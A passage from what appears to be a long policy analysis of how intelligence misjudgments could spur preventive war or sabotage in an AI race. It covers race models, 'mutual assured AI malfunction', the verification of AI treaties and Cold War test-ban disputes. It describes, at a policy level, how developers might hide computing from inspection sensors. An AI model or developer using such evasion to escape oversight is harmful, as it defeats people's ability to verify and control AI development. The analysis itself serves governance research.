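Overconfidence can push a leader past that threshold. In Friedman's surveys, statements that officials put at 90 percent were true 57 percent of the time. A leader who is told "90 percent" expects to lose 36 points by waiting, and attacks. With a calibrated estimate of 57 percent, she would expect to lose 23 and hold back against the same rival. Overestimating the rival's gain has the same effect. Even at 57 percent, if her analysts think the breakthrough would leave her country with 5 points instead of 10, her expected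 loss rises to nearly 26 and she attacks. These figures only illustrate the danger, because Friedman measured quick guesses rather than finished estimates.

Underestimating a rival is safer at first, but it can leave no time to negotiate. Suppose the rival's breakthrough is two years away, analysts say four, and the two governments need 18 months to negotiate limits. A leader who knew the true date could start talks now and finish with six months to spare. A leader who believes the estimate waits two years, then learns that the rival is about to succeed. The probability of a breakthrough is now close to 100 percent, she expects to lose 40 points, and there is no time to talk. She decides to attack, just as the leader who overestimated her rival did, but with less warning. If she never learns the truth, there is no war, but she still loses the 40 points.

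In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider when a state could race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, without a serious risk of war. Its rivals would have to miss the technology's importance, fail to discover the project, or believe that they could still win. A rival's intelligence failures can therefore prevent war. Katzke and Futerman think that a project of the necessary scale probably could not stay secret, and that people who argue for racing already assume that governments understand the stakes.

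Misjudging AI progress could also damage crisis stability, which is high when neither side in a confrontation sees an advantage in striking first. Fearon showed that no peaceful bargain can hold if the advantage of striking first is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war. If each side thinks it would win 65 percent of the time by attacking and 35 percent of the time if attacked, the advantage is 30 points. With costs of 10 points each, or 20 combined, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. If AI really gave the attacker only a 55 percent chance of winning, the advantage would be 10 points and a peaceful bargain would be possible.

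Fearon doubts that leaders often reason in such an extreme way, and did not find them doing so even in 1914. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. According to Rendall and colleagues, he has also argued that countermeasures could defeat AI designed to find submarines or shoot down every missile. They reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to attack.

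The strongest evidence against a preventive war over AI is how much damage it could do, because both leading countries have nuclear weapons. In the worked example, no forecast could justify a war with losses above 40 points. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country fighting to stop a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing project, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. When American agencies overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, the government responded by building more than 1,000 of its own by 1965, not by attacking. But leaders also have to forecast how destructive a war would be, and Katzke and Futerman point out that a leader might expect to keep a small strike on data centres from growing into a larger war.

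### What rivals know during a race

A leader who rules out an attack can still speed up her own programme and take more risks with it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, is how much a team minds losing, and at 1 the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

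The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. When μ is larger, ability matters more and cutting corners helps less.

| Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance is safest because a team that has no idea whether it is ahead gains little by taking risks. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams also know their rivals' capability, two strong teams that are close will cut corners, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". They also found an exception. When rivals are less hostile and capability matters little,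 it can be safer for teams to know each other's capability than to know only their own.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the best score always wins. In its model, luck gives the weaker side a chance, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how large that chance is. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high and the states are very hostile. In the main comparison, public knowledge becomes riskier at a decisiveness of 6, where a state that gives up a tenth of all possible precautions turns an even race into odds of about 65 to 35 in its favor. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because close rivals gain too little from cutting corners, and a state that learns it is far behind may stop trying. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

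A forecaster who thinks AI progress is predictable will worry more about openness than one who thinks it depends on lucky discoveries. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to show how predictability can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British were much more confident that a bomb would work, and they sped up their work. This history illustrates the researchers' model but does not test it.

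Hostility can also reverse the effect of a large gap. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a big lead lets the leader be careful. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the weaker state holds off from using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. When hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work. Accurate news that a bitter enemy is far ahead might then encourage a state to gamble.

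In these models, states either know the truth or know that they are uncertain, but a closed establishment can also make its leaders confident and wrong. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with open information, the leading side's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With enmity at 1 and a true lead of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If both sides wrongly believe the lead is 0.2, the leading side races as if that were true and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, higher than if they had no evidence about the lead.

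### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would start by spying. It could then secretly interfere with the training of the rival's models, openly attack power or cooling systems with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, fire missiles at data centres. The paper argues that such projects would be hard to protect, since building data centres underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. It predicts a stalemate, because a state that knew its project could be sabotaged would not try for dominance.

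Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect to lose its AI project if any rival thinks the project is an unacceptable risk. The threat of sabotage therefore depends on what the rival believes, and the rival could be mistaken. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* describes this kind of regime as stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

Critics doubt that states can see enough of each other's AI progress to judge it accurately. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives examples of both overestimating and underestimating a rival. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design that puts China ahead. Chips and data centres are easy to watch but are poor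 guides to progress, because better algorithms can substitute for them, as DeepSeek's did. States would also have to watch many companies at once, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Each side would also have a reason to spread false information to make its own progress look slower.

These errors are more likely to mislead when real bids for superintelligence are rare. If a rival makes a real bid in one year out of twenty, and an agency detects 90 percent of real bids but raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years, only about a third of its alarms will be real. In the earlier example, a leader who assumes that a "90 percent accurate" warning is 90 percent likely to be true would attack when the probability of a real bid was about half of what would justify it.

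Hendrycks and Khoja answered Arnold and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. In their view, states will spy on and threaten each other's projects whatever anyone recommends, so it is better to agree on how serious different acts of sabotage are and to let rivals verify projects. The threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the final stage of development to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also say a threat can work without a precise limit. For example, nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

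They are right about races in general. The missile gap shows that rivals misjudge each other even without a sabotage doctrine, and a leader who can slow a rival's training run is better off than one who must choose between doing nothing and war. But their reply doesn't resolve a problem with sabotage that seems to carry little risk. If the leader in the example thinks secret sabotage would work and lose only 5 points, it is worthwhile once the breakthrough is more than 12.5 percent likely. If there is also a one in ten chance that sabotage leads to a war that loses 200 points, the expected loss returns to 25 points and the threshold to 62.5 percent. So an agency that underrates the danger of escalation can lead its leader to act at a fifth of the probability that would justify sabotage, even if it judges the rival's AI correctly.

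Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states respond to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human help, but this limit is also hard to see from outside. Rendall and colleagues think coding agents' role in AI engineering may already be an early stage of such a recursion. A spy could probably learn that a company uses AI for most of its research, but might struggle to tell when people had stopped making the important decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* similarly argues that MAIM's limits are unclear and that states could not monitor them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that victims might not know who had sabotaged them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can still work in that case, because a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start a recursion.

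Security measures could make the problem worse. Aschenbrenner's isolated data centres and strict need-to-know rules would protect an American project from theft but make it harder for China to see whether the project was harmless. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that if companies became very good at stopping cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and deterrence would become very unstable.

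There is little direct evidence about how people would behave in an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics (2024)* reports what facilitators observed in 43 sessions, over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Theft of model weights or algorithms was one of the most common events across the games. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. The facilitators also concluded that people with only public information are likely to misunderstand the situation.

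The thefts fit Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that spying on AI companies is easy. They also support Arnold's worry that spying to check on a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to overtake it. But these are facilitators' impressions, not results from a controlled experiment. Players also face no real consequences, and the designers choose what the game's AI can do. A more useful test for forecasting would give some groups an accurate estimate of a rival's progress and others an inflated one, then compare how often each set of groups attacked.

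### Whether uncertainty makes leaders cautious

If uncertainty is safer, as in the race models, better forecasts might not be good for peace. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. The model gives racing a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. When both states are sure what it takes to succeed, the leader is confident of winning and the laggard grows desperate. Moderate uncertainty widens the range of situations in which pausing is the best choice for each state. The pressure to race is greatest when the states are nearly level, and public estimates put China's best models only months behind America's. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause.

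In one model, a state pauses if it thinks that losing control of AI would be bad enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* instead assumes that a catastrophe harms everyone equally, whoever deploys first. The harm is then the same in every option the players compare, so it doesn't affect their decision, and they deploy early even when they expect to lose by it. An honest estimate of the danger can slow the race if a state's own restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, but otherwise leaders may race even if they understand the danger perfectly.

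Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war but also more careless about losing control of AI. This fits the surveyed American practitioners' complaint that their colleagues underestimated how fast AI was advancing. One dramatic demonstration of AI's capabilities could end this restraint.

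Uncertainty can also push leaders towards attack. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that preventive war becomes attractive when a government is unsure whether an opponent is about to gain an advantage. A government that thinks it has time to respond to a rival's advance has less reason to act first. The weaker side loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but it has a much stronger reason to strike if they arrive abruptly and give a decisive advantage.

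The same uncertainty about a rival's project can lead to opposite choices, depending on how much warning a leader expects. For example, a leader may think that her country is equally likely to lose nothing or 60 points from a rival's project, and that it would lose 25 by attacking. If she can wait, find out whether the project is harmless and still attack in time, her average loss from waiting is 12.5 points, so she waits. If the project could succeed before she could respond, her average loss from waiting is 30, so she attacks. An agency that tells her she has a year's warning when she has a month gives her false comfort, while the opposite error may lead her to start a war.

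Pruet and colleagues note that clearer information can also embolden a government to attack, because it may see its rival well enough to be confident of winning. Better calibration does not always help keep the peace either. The Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied were too cautious, and the best correction for their forecasts of 60 percent was 71 percent. In the example where an attack is worthwhile above 62.5 percent, a leader given the uncorrected forecast would wait, while one given the corrected forecast would attack.

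## What secrecy does to the verification of AI agreements

Two governments that fear each other's AI could agree to limit it. Each would then want to check that the other was keeping its promise, which arms-control experts call verification. Intelligence agencies usually make the final judgment using secret evidence, so secrecy and rank can distort it just as they can distort a forecast. Secrecy also makes inspections harder to agree on, because inspectors would see more than whether a government is complying.

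### Why proof of compliance can help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states may keep spending heavily on weapons, even when agreed limits would save them money, because inspections that catch cheating can also reveal military weaknesses. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by giving inspectors enough access. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A workable deal needs enough access for the rival to catch cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

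In one model of arms control, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing except compliance, even if inspectors sometimes miss a violation. Otherwise, inspections thorough enough to catch violations may also expose other secrets. This trade-off becomes severe when the banned activity is small, quick or easy to mistake for civilian work, because inspectors then have to visit more places and look more closely. It is also severe when the same sites hold other secrets. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which governments could count by spying.

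Iraq stopped its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American agencies knew that Iraq had concealed weapons work before, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them, and the secrecy that protected Saddam's government from a coup helped bring about the invasion that removed it.

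### What inspectors would see in AI

The trade-off affects the parts of an AI programme differently.

| What a treaty might limit | How visible it is from outside | What an inspector might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Large buildings with heavy power use, visible to satellites | Where to aim sabotage or missiles |
| Chips | Easy to count in a known building, hard to find if scattered | How much computing power the country has |
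| Training runs | Hard to tell from other heavy computing | The developer's methods and data |
| Model weights | A file that anyone with access can copy | The finished model itself |

Checking a limit on the size of data centres might take little more than satellite pictures and power records, much as checking the warship limits took only spies. A rule about what a model can do is much harder to check, because someone has to test the model and confirm that it is the one the developer uses. The things that are safest to inspect therefore give the least information about how capable a country's AI is.

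Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at civilian companies that play no part in national security. Companies own most AI data centres, but many of those companies also work for governments and have commercial secrets worth stealing. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that governments also want to keep the civilian benefits of the technology they are limiting.

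### From a flagged site to an accusation

Inspectors face the same problem of false alarms as an agency watching for a rival's bid for superintelligence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suspect sites break the rules. A test that catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other sites will flag 45 violators and 95 innocent sites, so only 32 percent of the flagged sites are breaking the rules.

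A second test with the same accuracy would raise the figure to 81 percent for sites that fail both, but only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both tests mistake the same kind of legitimate computing for a banned training run, the figure stays at 32 percent.

An overconfident analyst may see one failed test and report a 90 percent chance of a violation because she confuses the share of violators that fail with the share of failures that are violators. Pressure from above can have a similar effect even when she calculates correctly. If she estimates 32 percent but the president is known to think 95 percent, six reviewers who each move the estimate a tenth of the way towards his view will raise it to 62 percent, which an official could honestly call a likely violation. If the test is classified, few outsiders can ask how often innocent sites fail it.

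Refusing an inspection can also be weak evidence of a violation, because innocent sites may have secrets to protect. Suppose 90 percent of violators would turn inspectors away, but so would half of the innocent sites. If 1 site in 20 is a violator, only about 9 percent of the sites that refuse would be violators. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, note that a treaty could presume that a party that refuses to cooperate is in violation. Such a rule would discourage stalling, but it would also have led to the wrong conclusion about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

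### The Soviet nuclear tests that looked too big

The longest public dispute over this kind of judgment concerned Soviet nuclear tests. In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were observing the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. The fullest history of the dispute is van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993).

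American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, the vibrations that an explosion sends through the Earth. They used a formula of this form:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for local rock

American scientists had worked out A and B mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, explains that the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid and carries the waves strongly. The same bomb therefore produced a stronger signal there. American scientists had known of such differences since the 1960s. In 1965, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

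The US government kept its values of A and B secret, so this example uses invented numbers to show how much the correction matters. Suppose B is 0.75 and an explosion in Kazakhstan registers 0.3 magnitude units higher than the same explosion in Nevada. Without a correction, analysts would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal 150-kiloton test would look like 380 kilotons. If they corrected for only half the difference, it would look like 240 kilotons.

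The Air Force unit that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well above the limit in 1976, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow. In 1977 the unit's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for geology, but it recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. Analysts who expect more blame for a missed violation than for a false alarm have good reason to make that choice. The smaller correction meant that compliant tests close to the limit would look like violations.

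Critics of the Soviet Union saw the correction as a political device. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained that after the correction halved the estimates, the Soviets nearly doubled the yields of their tests and again appeared to be over the limit. Yields could also have risen because Soviet testers began cautiously and then moved up to the limit.

### Open seismologists and the CIA disagree with the charge

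In December 1985 President Reagan publicly reported that the Soviet Union had "likely violated" the treaty, and he repeated the charge in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. Some accusers put individual tests at between 260 and 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes, seismologists who published their work openly, found that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical in size, at close to the legal limit of 150 kilotons. That is what one would expect if the Soviet government was testing up to the limit.

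Expert panels working for the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency reached similar conclusions and recommended a new method of estimating yields. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, opposed it, arguing that seismic readings were not a sound basis for judging Soviet tests. The CIA adopted the new method anyway in January 1986, and its estimates of Soviet yields fell by about 20 percent, as Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon*. The new method still put a few tests above 150 kilotons, but most seismologists thought the excess was within the margin of error.

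Even after the estimates were corrected, the administration told Congress again in 1987 that Soviet violations were likely. In June 1988 the head of the government's arms control agency explained that officials called violations likely because they could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He was treating uncertainty about the tests as evidence of violations.

Officials also misused the margin of error. Analysts said seismic estimates of nuclear test yields had a "factor of 2" uncertainty, meaning that 95 percent of readings would fall between half and twice the true yield. A Pentagon official told senators that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore, "with 95 percent probability", be as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of reading 150 or lower, and that the chance of three such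 tests all doing so was about one in 64,000. A country that cheated therefore could not count on random errors to hide the true size of its tests every time.

Random measurement errors also make some legal tests look illegal. If a country conducts 20 tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will be measured at 225 kilotons or more. By 1988 about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, and the same methods put a similar number of American tests above it. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviets were complying. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had told a Senate committee the same thing in 1987.

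Outsiders could publish the geological argument because seismic stations around the world recorded the tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the false claims of cheating on a failure to account properly for the geology of the two test sites. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, alleges that the charges were known to be false from the start. The half-correction of 1977 looks more like excessive caution than a lie, but it is harder to excuse officials who repeated the charge after 1986.

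### What the joint tests of 1988 settled

In August and September 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests from close by. The Americans favored a method called CORRTEX, which calculates the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140, the planned yield. The State Department said the test was within the limit. Washington was therefore asking others to overlook the kind of small excess it had counted against Moscow.

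Seismologists also estimated the yield of the Soviet test of 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two seismic estimates and got 113 kilotons. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, used four stations within 750 kilometres of the explosion and got 118. So seismic methods could give consistent answers when scientists allowed for the geology or used waves that were less affected by it.

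The joint tests should also have let outsiders check the official estimates of past tests, since the Soviets supplied the yields of five earlier explosions. The US government refused to publish them, although van der Vink and Paine report that Moscow had agreed to their release. In 1989 a Soviet journal printed the yields of many old tests. A station in Norway had good recordings of four of these tests, and the printed yields of all four fitted the seismic readings to within 30 percent.

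In June 1990 the American and Soviet presidents signed new rules that allowed on-site inspectors for nuclear tests above 35 kilotons and close-up measurement for tests above 50. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) then gave the most authoritative assessment of earlier charges that the Soviets had broken the treaty. It ruled out any major Soviet violation since 1976 and found the record consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches, for which the committee saw no clear military reason.

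Van der Vink and Paine blame the dispute on officials who opposed any further limits on testing and were also responsible for judging whether limits could be verified. They were not neutral either, since Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for an environmental group that had installed seismic stations in Kazakhstan. But the CIA's revision and the Senate committee's verdict support their account of the yields, and neither body had an obvious reason to favor Moscow. The two governments could also have found the right correction much earlier. Under the treaty, they were to exchange data on tests of known yield after ratification. But President Carter preferred to seek a complete test ban, and the Reagan administration avoided early ratification, so the exchange did not happen until June 1988.

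### Proposed ways to check AI agreements

The checks that researchers have proposed for AI also depend on estimates. Baker and colleagues consider rules for developers that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to check that a developer's chips did the work it declared and that no other large-scale computing is happening in secret. The paper describes six methods for doing this.

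| Method | What it measures | How soon it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip's own record of its work | After substantial research, and some chips may need replacing | Inspectors must trust the chip's supplier |
| Taps on network cables | Data passing between chips | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware | The analysis software does not yet exist |
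| Physical sensors | Signals such as power use | Could fit existing chips once researchers solve several problems | A developer may fake the declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | With little preparation | Cheats may be few or loyal |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | With little preparation | Some people lie well |
| National spying | Intercepts, hacking and agents' reports | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

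Baker and colleagues think that each method could verify compliance on its own once fully developed. The methods that involve people could start soonest. The technical ones can probably be evaded until engineers make substantial progress, which depends on funding, trials and expert attempts to defeat the equipment. Replacing chips would take longer than attaching devices to them. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, because on-site measurement did not become part of the test treaty until 16 years after it was signed.

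The paper also proposes ways to limit what inspectors learn. Both sides would vet the equipment, and a small computing cluster that both had physically secured would analyse the data. Inspectors would learn whether the declared work matched the measurements without receiving the model or its training data. Whistleblowers would report privately on a narrow set of breaches, and smaller projects would be exempt. The 1990 nuclear rules addressed the same problem more simply, by using devices to limit what the measuring equipment could pick up and by requiring escorts for Soviet visitors at all times.

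Sensors would probably raise the same difficulty as the Soviet tests did. Inspectors would use power readings to estimate how much computing a site had done, then compare the total with what the developer declared. A site with 100,000 chips running for 90 days has 216 million chip-hours to account for. If the estimate could be wrong by 5 percent, a developer might hide almost 11 million chip-hours, which is enough to run 5,000 chips for the whole period and large enough to fall under the rules.

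If the errors were random, the developer would be taking a serious risk by hiding work. But if it knew that the formula consistently underestimated its kind of chip, it could hide work safely every month. A formula that consistently overestimated would make honest developers look guilty, as the Nevada formula did. Inspectors could find such a bias by measuring sites that run a known job, as the test treaty called for measuring explosions of known yield.

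Protecting company secrets would make it harder for outsiders to catch a mistake like the half-correction of 1977. Anyone with a seismic station could record a Soviet test, but only the inspectors' equipment would record the traffic inside a data centre. Governments could still publish the inspectors' method, its results on known computing jobs and the share of innocent sites that failed. Independent researchers could then check the method without seeing anyone's model.

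A treaty on how governments themselves use AI would be even harder to verify. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) observes that the most important uses in foreign policy are the least visible, because states and their suppliers both have reasons to hide them.

### What a treaty has to forecast

Inspectors need to know how quickly a violator could gain an advantage, because that determines how often they must catch it. Let G be the value to a government of secretly building a banned system, compared with having no deal, and S the value to it of keeping the deal. In any month a secret project succeeds with probability λ, and inspectors detect a project that has not yet succeeded with probability τ. Leaving out the cost of the project and the lower weight that governments give to the future, Coe and Vaynman's condition for a government to stay honest is:

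S × (λ + τ(1 − λ)) ≥ λG

Inspections deter a secret project when the expected loss from ending the deal is at least as large as the expected gain from success. The deal ends if the project succeeds or inspectors catch it. Suppose the secret system is worth 100 points and the deal 10. Inspectors then need a 39 percent chance of catching the project each month if it would take 24 months on average, and an 82 percent chance if it would take 12.

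An agency that thinks cheating takes two years when it takes one will accept inspections too weak to deter it. An agency that makes the opposite mistake will demand intrusive access that the other side may refuse, in which case an agreement that would have worked will fail. Either outcome could add to the fears that make preventive war tempting.

A treaty also needs a forecast of how long its limits will stay useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limits on the computing power used to train a model, as a rough substitute for judging whether the model is safe. But developers learn to do more with the same computing power. If efficiency triples every year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a limit set at a tenth of the computing power a dangerous system needs today would allow such a system to be trained in about two years.

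In 1990, a Senate committee showed how to ask for forecasts of this kind. It asked the country's top military officer how large a Soviet violation would have to be to matter, and the energy secretary what such a violation would require. Their answers went into a National Intelligence Estimate on monitoring the treaty. The Soviets could have cheated, for example, by hiding a 300-kiloton explosion in a huge cavity so that it looked like 35 kilotons, but digging the cavity would have taken years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

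For AI, the matching questions are how large a secret project would have to be to threaten others and how long it would take. If a violator needs two years to build a hidden data centre, and inspectors have a 10 percent chance of noticing it each month, they have a 92 percent chance of catching it before it is finished. If the violator can finish in three months by diverting chips from a legal site, that chance falls to 27 percent. Both figures assume that the chance of detection each month doesn't depend on earlier months, but a well-hidden project might escape inspectors every month for the same reason.

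## What has been tried to correct closed forecasts

In one dispute over Soviet forces, the US government showed outsiders its secret evidence and let them write a rival estimate. The Senate committee that settled the argument over Soviet nuclear tests in 1990 had reviewed that dispute in 1978. Governments have also tried formal dissents, prediction markets, outside testers and offices that look decades ahead. Most of these remedies corrected one fault but not others, and several of the American ones had lost staff, money or independence by late 2026.

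### Team B

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent people outside the agencies, believed that National Intelligence Estimates underrated Soviet strategic weapons. In August 1975 it asked President Ford to order a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Three outside panels then worked from the agencies' data. Two studied technical questions, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied what the Soviet leaders wanted. The name "Team B" usually refers to Pipes's panel.

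In their Top Secret report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), Pipes and his colleagues on Team B accused the estimators of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The estimators believed that Moscow saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and wanted its missiles mainly to deter an attack. Team B believed that Moscow thought it could fight and win such a war, and warned of a threat that might peak between 1980 and 1983. It also complained that the estimators missed the combined effect of Soviet weapons by judging each one separately.

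The complaint about mirror-imaging was a good one, since CIA analysts had misjudged the timing of the first Soviet bomb partly by relying on the American timetable. But the board had asked the panel a one-sided question, whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates allowed. The panel had twelve weeks, and by its own account its members were chosen because they already took "a more somber view". Suppose such a panel would report a greater threat 95 percent of the time whether or not the threat was real. The president would then learn nothing from its conclusion and would have to weigh each of its arguments separately.

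Many of Team B's specific claims held up badly. It expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had built fewer than half that many. Team B found no sign of a working Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. In 1983 the CIA concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed starting around 1976, the year of Team B's report. A Pentagon contractor's interviews with former Soviet officials after the Cold War suggested that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness.

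Team B's defenders can point to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, which fits the team's forecast that Moscow would take more risks, and to the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which Western governments underestimated. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of Team B's report, argues that the same analytical mistakes still affect American assessments of adversaries. That may be true, but Team B mostly replaced one assumption about Soviet motives with another.

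The fullest official review is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The committee thought outside review was legitimate, though it did not try to decide who was right about the Soviets. It praised the two technical panels, whose members had a real exchange with the agencies' analysts, but found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the third panel's outcome. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous opponents, so differences in rank also distorted the exercise. Someone also leaked one-sided accounts to the press. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise a disguised political effort to make the estimate bleaker.

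The committee rejected a press report that Team B had turned the 1976 estimate "around 180 degrees". But a 1989 CIA review found that estimates written between 1974 and 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their long-range nuclear forces. Some of those estimates came before Team B, so the panel can't have caused the whole error, but it pushed towards overstatement.

The 2004 act that created the Director of National Intelligence requires the office to ensure that agencies get alternative analysis where appropriate. The committee's main advice was that a rival team should include people who disagree with each other, and the act doesn't guarantee this.

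### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

A formal dissent takes fewer resources than a rival team, but it leaves the majority's judgment in place. In the October 2002 estimate, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for uranium centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, saying the evidence did not add up to "a compelling case". It accepted the view of Energy Department centrifuge specialists that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and probably meant for artillery rockets. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

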